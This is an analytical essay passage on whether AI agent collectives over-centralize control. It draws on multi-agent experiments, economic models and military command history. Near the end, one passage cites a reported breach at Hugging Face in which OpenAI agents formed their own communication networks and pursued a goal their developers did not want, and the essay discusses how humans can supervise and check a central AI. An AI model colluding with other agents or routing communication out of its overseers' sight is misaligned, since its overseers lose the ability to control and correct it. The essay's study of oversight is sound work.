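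The experimenters then added a lead with no jobs of its own. In some runs only the lead could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Both kinds of lead improved the results at every team size. When the experimenters also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, even when the lead could only advise and the agents still made the decisions.

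Clear priorities could make the lead unnecessary. In another setting, four programmers' agents competed to get their fixes into a piece of software before a deadline. The coordinator achieved 92 to 93 percent of the best possible value, and the ordinary teams achieved about 80 percent. Teams reached 97 percent when every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead announced which fix to drop. Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead. A commander's intent is supposed to let soldiers work without close direction in the same way.

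More communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic where each patient had an agent, teams of Opus 5 agents had to fit in urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced. The teams succeeded 81.0 percent of the time when agents could read shared patient notes but not message each other, and 69.5 percent when they could do both. Firmer instructions about booking helped far more than removing messaging. Across all the clinic scenarios, they raised the messaging teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the coordinator's 84.3 percent.

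Central authority helped least when the problem was unread messages. Agents for a group of friends had to place a shared food order or book a trip that respected one person's special request. The request was sent to the agent placing the order at least 94 percent of the time, but entered that agent's context before it ordered only 47 to 67 percent of the time. Among Opus 5 teams that had failed, letting only a lead place the order rescued 47.4 percent, hardly more than the 45.5 percent that succeeded when they tried again. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73.1 percent. In Saigon, too, the people with the power to decide did not have the correct headcount.

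These failures fit the observation in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, but struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Copies of one model have more trouble coordinating because they tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread themselves across shared resources. Giving each agent a different number raised the average jobs completed from 6.00 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine the same number did not produce these gains. The different numbers provided some of the coordination that would otherwise have to come from an orchestrator.

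### A thousand agents on one proof

Some companies already run much larger teams than these. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days. Lance Martin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* how 1,000 agents running an early version of a newer model then reproduced the result with general tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newer model formalized the proof in 30 hours.

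Proofs suit large teams unusually well. Agents can work on many of the intermediate results separately, and a proof-checking program, rather than a superior, checks each step. A shared database lets agents look up what others have finished instead of asking them, much as Delta does for Ukrainian drone crews. Few jobs provide such quick and certain feedback, and soldiers on patrol in Afghanistan had almost none.

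The second proof took about a ninth of the time, but this does not show that a particular way of organizing agents works best. The second team had a better model and far more agents, and it was repeating something Anthropic already knew was possible.

### Control that the experimenters chose

In the experiments, people largely decided how much control the orchestrator would have before the agents began. Kim and colleagues assigned each team its structure, Peng and colleagues set delegation with a number, and Srinivasan and colleagues wrote the rules for who reviewed whose work. The results show how well a given level of control works, but not whether an orchestrator that could choose its own level would take too much.

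Nguyen and colleagues came closest, because their agents chose what to delegate and to whom. About 35 percent of the resulting teams formed a simple chain, and 24 percent centered on a specialist. In 10 percent, one agent delegated directly to the others. Only 3 percent built a hierarchy with several levels, but the mechanism let each agent supervise only the work it had delegated, so none could take over the whole job.

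A direct test would let an orchestrator decide, for each task, whether to state only the purpose, prescribe every step or do the work itself. The experimenters would then run the same task at each level of control to see which worked best. They could also give some orchestrators a live view of everything their workers did, as Predator drones gave generals. If those orchestrators prescribed more steps and got worse results than the others, the live view would have caused over-centralization.

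## Whether large AI collectives would over-centralize

An AI collective is a large group of AI agents, often copies of one model, that work toward a common goal. Nobody has observed a collective of millions organize itself, so predictions about how much control its centre would take rest mostly on argument. Experiments with small teams test a few steps of that argument.

An AI collective could be far more centralized than any army without being over-centralized, if its centre made decisions at least as well as the agents on the spot. Some writers think a centre could do this.

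### Copies of one executive

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google with AIs in every job. Its human chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees, and much of what he knows about them comes from filtered reports. Google could run as many copies of an AI Pichai as it had chips for. The copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers, plan every product and review every change to the company's code. Patel predicts "a level of micromanagement that makes founder mode look quaint", referring to the habit some company founders have of running the details themselves.

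A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialized copies of itself and absorb what they learned. It could do this by reading their summaries, exchanging models' internal numerical representations with them, or changing its own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one executive. It could simulate the results of a decision before making it.

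Patel thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that such firms will work roughly this way. He accepts that a firm that plans everything internally needs an outside test, such as profit and loss, or its plans can drift from what customers want. In a footnote he also suggests that agents might do better with a restricted channel, because compressing a message forces the sender to work out what matters. That is sensible, but compression leaves information out, which is hard to reconcile with perfect communication.

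Much of what he describes could also count as delegation. A copy that runs Gmail and has read every complaint from its users has local knowledge. If it makes Gmail's decisions itself, it is doing the job of a good local manager, and it also shares the centre's aims and skill. Armies use training and commander's intent to try to get the same result from human officers. The company centralizes a decision only when mega-Sundar makes it for the Gmail copy.

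### When headquarters can learn what the shop knows

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never gather the scattered knowledge an economy depends on. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether AI removes that obstacle. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example of two cafés in a chain. Each manager must work to learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify that effort, so she works harder at it when she expects to keep more of the proceeds.

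Two numbers decide who should own the cafés. The first, *λ*, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, *α*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of her productivity a manager would keep if she worked alone. If headquarters can acquire the local knowledge, central ownership is certain to do better when

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

With *α* at 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as productive. When only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the cafés do better if the managers own them. Headquarters gains nothing from an oven it does not know how to use profitably, and a manager who owns the oven has more reason to learn about her customers.

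Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI turns the second situation into the first, because sales records, transcripts and trained models now hold much of what only a shopkeeper used to know. AI also lets headquarters handle more shops at once. With *n* managers and a headquarters that can keep track of *m* of them, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*n*/*m*) × (1 + *α*(*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1)).

With sixty cafés and *α* again at 0.2, coordination must multiply productivity by about 7.2 if headquarters can follow only ten cafés, but by 1.2 if it can follow all sixty.

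The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite early evidence from the 1980s, when the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central buyers chose what each store stocked. The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent.

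The two chains are good examples of lost local freedom, but they are only two cases, and both predate modern AI. The retail figures show that big firms grew, not where those firms make their decisions. In a survey by Bloom and colleagues, plant managers had more freedom when their firms used shared-record software. Newer evidence is just as ambiguous. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,100 firms in which public companies cut layers of management after they adopted AI. Removing those layers could have moved decisions either up or down the hierarchy.

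The model also fits a collective of AI agents only loosely. It favors leaving cafés to their managers because a share of the profits motivates them, but an AI agent presumably needs no such share to make an effort, which removes one argument for delegation. However, the formulas leave out delay and the mistakes headquarters makes when it wrongly thinks it knows the situation, and these did much of the damage in Saigon and on Koh Tang.

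Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss delay separately, along with other conditions that still favour local decisions:

- An answer from the centre would take too long, as with a rover on Mars or some drones in combat.
- The link may fail.
- The situation is so rare that there is little data about it.
- Conditions are changing quickly, or something happens that nobody planned for.
- The law requires a human decision, or people simply want one.

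They expect the technical exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. War will probably be among the last exceptions to disappear, because it combines the first four. An essay published by the IMF (2025) makes a similar point about the Soviet Union, whose planners could manage standardized production but faltered when technology was uncertain.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to share. A café chain's head office knows about marketing and supply, and AI could give an independent café owner the same skills. The military equivalent would be a captain whose software gives him the division planners' knowledge, so that he needs to ask them less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility, but think the centre keeps its advantage where decisions depend heavily on one another.

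Others defend Hayek directly. The AI company Thinking Machines, in a passage quoted by DBx (2026), calls productive knowledge "tacit, local, fleeting" and thinks any centralized intelligence would have trouble collecting it. In *Context Engineering*, cpwalker says the hard part is deciding what the AI needs to know. The captain at the mill had the same problem with his colonel. These objections are strongest against a centre that decides everything. As a reader pointed out on the Cosmos Institute site, they do not rule out a society much more centralized than today's.

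### What goes missing between agents

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) tested how well local knowledge reaches a central agent. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to find facts such as the publication years of five books. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In the others, an orchestrator could not search but could send questions to workers running the same model, and it saw only their final answers. Some facts were newer than the models' training data, so no orchestrator could have remembered them.

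| Arrangement | Older facts, correct | Newer facts, correct |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that searches for itself | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate or answer from memory | 74% | 64% |

The orchestrators often added wrong details to their orders. One treated *The Calamity Club*, a new book, as a film and told its worker to find the release year. In another case, a worker did not report that a website had blocked it, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that met the same block. GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth rates fell from 89 percent to 35 percent when it had to delegate.

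The last row is the closest to a test of whether an orchestrator does too much of the work itself. Orchestrators that could choose whether to delegate answered 21 percent of the items from memory and scored two or three points lower than those that had to delegate. This is over-centralization on a very small scale, though such a small gap is weak evidence of a general tendency.

The single agent, the most centralized arrangement, did best on the newer facts. It made every decision and also saw the search results. Problems arose when one agent made the decisions and another did the searching. In slides for their chapter, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson call putting knowledge and decisions in the same place a key principle of organizational design, and the experiment supports this. It does not show that one agent could handle a large job, because four or five facts fit easily into one context and collectives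 exist to do work that is too large for that.

Reports lose more information when they pass through several levels. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small games with hidden rules. One agent played eight rounds of a game and remembered them all. In a chain of eight agents, each played one round and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

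A chain of agents that passed on the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm by itself. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. In the games where the loss was largest, letting the writers read the full record of earlier rounds recovered 70 to 82 percent of it, with notes of the same length. A human chain of command relies on summaries of summaries, so a central AI that read the original records would have an advantage over a general.

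Reading everything takes a lot of compute, however. If a million workers each produced a record of 10,000 tokens, the total would be ten billion tokens, enough to fill 50,000 contexts of 200,000 tokens. Fifty thousand copies of the centre could read it all once, but they would then have to tell each other what they had read, probably in summaries.

### The queue with copies

The commander in the earlier queue example could make twelve decisions an hour, and each of his units asked for two. Sixty units would ask for 120 an hour. The centre would need at least eleven copies of the commander, because ten would be busy for the whole of an average hour and the queue would still grow without limit.

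Copies have a big advantage over separate human commanders if they can share one line of questions. Twelve commanders with five units each would be busy 83 percent of the time, and each unit would wait half an hour on average for an answer. If all sixty units joined one line and the next free copy answered, twelve copies would be just as busy, but the average wait for an answer would fall to about six minutes, because idle copies could take a rush of questions from one area. This works only if every copy knows every unit's situation. Human commanders could not manage that, but copies with access to the same records might.

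The copies would also have to agree, or two of them might promise the same reserve platoon to different companies. Suppose each copy must read every decision the others make, which takes *r* minutes per decision. With *c* copies, each makes 120/*c* decisions an hour at five minutes apiece and reads all the rest. It can keep up if

600/*c* + 120*r*(1 − 1/*c*) < 60.

| Time to read another copy's decision | Copies needed |
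|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| 6 seconds | 13 |
| 15 seconds | 20 |
| 20 seconds | 29 |
| 30 seconds or more | No number is enough |

Adding copies divides up the decisions but does not reduce how much each copy has to read. At 30 seconds per decision, reading 120 decisions an hour leaves no time for anything else. The centre could assign each copy an area and let it read only the decisions that affect that area, but a copy that decides for five units and monitors its neighbours is doing the job of a battalion commander.

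Five minutes per decision is a human speed. A model that needed only five seconds could make 720 decisions an hour, and a single copy could answer all sixty units in about six seconds on average. But the units would also be AI agents and would work faster too. If each asked a question every five minutes, 720 would arrive every hour and the queue would again grow without limit. Speeding up both sides would not by itself prevent the backlog, because the centre can keep up only if each unit settles enough questions itself.

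The table also assumes that each copy accepts the decisions it reads, which may be too generous.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer asked groups of agents to agree on a number when no agent had a preference. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 percent of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3 percent. The agents were small Qwen3 models, which are weak by current standards. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that ordinary algorithms guarantee agreement in situations where agents fail to reach it through discussion, so programmers could impose a rule instead.

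Not all stronger models coordinate well without instructions. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), GPT-6 Astra coordinated through a shared store of notes in all 50 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 2 of 50. Agents can also agree too easily. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 1,913 records of teams that settled on an answer before any agent had independently checked it.

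Language models may not design good chains of command either. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compares team hierarchies designed by people with ones designed by language models. The models' hierarchies generally had more levels and spread subordinates less evenly among managers. The variance in the number of subordinates per manager was 7.48 for the models' designs and 1.48 for the human ones, and adding a second model as a critic reduced the models' figure only to 5.08. More levels do not necessarily mean that the top keeps more decisions, but a manager with too many subordinates will have a long queue.

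### Blame, distrust, nostalgia and practice

An AI orchestrator has no career to protect, so it need not share a commander's fear of blame, but training could produce something similar. If developers penalized an orchestrator whenever a worker made a mistake, but never for the time workers spent waiting, it would probably learn to check everything. Rewarding the whole team's result, including its speed and cost, would discourage this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes two possible training signals for the step in which an orchestrator combines its workers' results. One is the team's overall reward, and the other is a narrower check, such as whether the combined result contains a key fact. The prediction about over-checking rests on argument, but a fairly inexpensive experiment could test it.

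Patel expects distrust to disappear because copies would want the same thing. Copies with the same instructions might avoid the kind of doubt McNamara had about Admiral Anderson, but they can still disagree about facts. In the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, a worker looked up *A Gathering of Shadows* and reported that it came out in 2016. The orchestrator, running the same model, concluded "Subagent is wrong" because it thought it remembered 2022.

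Like the brigadier who placed individual soldiers in Iraq, that orchestrator relied on old knowledge over a fresher view. But nostalgia for the field cannot explain its behaviour, because it had never worked there. Its skills were also as current as the worker's, whereas a general's experience as a captain may be twenty years out of date. Shared skill supports delegation as much as control, because the centre has no reason to think it would do the worker's job better with the same information.

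Centralized control harms human juniors by denying them practice, but this harm mostly disappears in an AI collective. A model does not lose its ability to make decisions when an orchestrator makes them for a week, and a collective can replace a poor worker with a copy of its best one. The problem could return if developers train the next model on records in which workers always asked permission, because that model would learn to do the same.

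### One mistake everywhere

Copying also copies mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model bet on which of two answers was true. The copies tended to be wrong about the same questions. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is *ρ*, then *n* copies are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

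independent forecasters. At the measured correlation of 0.70, ten copies are worth 1.4 and a thousand are still worth only 1.4. Pairs of different models had a correlation of 0.40, which would make ten forecasters worth 2.2.

These were small models answering questions about common misconceptions, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger ones. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so better models may not solve the problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agreement among copies can look like confirmation when they share a blind spot.

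Delegation does not solve this, because copies that decide separately can still all make the same mistake. Central control adds another danger, because mega-Sundar can learn a false lesson from one copy and pass it to all the others within minutes. Lamb complained that good tactics spread too slowly between American brigades in Iraq, but slow spread also gives an organization time to notice a bad tactic. A collective could keep some of that protection by trying a new method in one part before adopting it everywhere.

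Losing communications would hurt a centralized collective most. If its workers wait for instructions, an enemy can stop them all by jamming the network. AI workers could switch to acting alone more easily than captains who have spent years asking permission, provided they already know the purpose of the task and carry a capable model. A small drone may not have the computing power to run one.

### Too little supervision

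Some central coordination would be valuable even if every agent were well-meaning. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains how agents that reason alike can overload a resource they share. A central coordinator can tell half of them to wait.

People also have reason to fear agents that are not well-meaning. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) cites a breach of the AI model host Hugging Face in which OpenAI agents formed their own communication networks and worked together toward a goal their developers did not want. An agent in such a group is a poor judge of whether the group should stop. A human supervisor who sees the danger has the kind of wider view that Lamb requires before a senior overrides a junior.

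Close supervision soon produces more requests than people can review, though. If a thousand agents each ask for two approvals an hour and a person can give twelve, the job needs at least 167 people working without breaks. A smaller staff would have to hurry and might approve requests without reading them. It would be more practical to require approval only for dangerous actions, such as entering an outside computer system, and to have separate software monitor the rest. Someone would still need to be responsible for the overall result, like the safety lead in the sepsis experiment.

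### Who controls the centre

Centralizing a firm under a powerful AI could leave people with little control over it. Patel expects the AI executives of his imagined firm to know almost everything about it while the shareholders know "roughly nothing". Owners could also keep control without centralizing the work, by letting agents divide it among themselves but still deciding what the agents may spend, which systems they may enter and when they must stop.

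Giving people formal authority may not be enough if they don't use it much. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional scenario, not a forecast, most countries still legally require companies to have human directors, but the directors increasingly use AI to do their work.

Human owners also have motives to micromanage that AI agents may lack. A company that has to pay for an agent's mistake may demand approval for every step, just as generals wanted to watch every strike they would have to answer for. Even agents that are excellent at delegating could then spend their time waiting for a person. This route to over-centralization requires the fewest assumptions about future AI, because people already behave this way.

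A central AI could make human control easier by giving people one place to set priorities and stop the work. But owners who see only its summaries would depend on it for information, as generals in Afghanistan depended on isolated teams. To check the central AI, they would need access to the workers' original records and a way to read them that it does not control.
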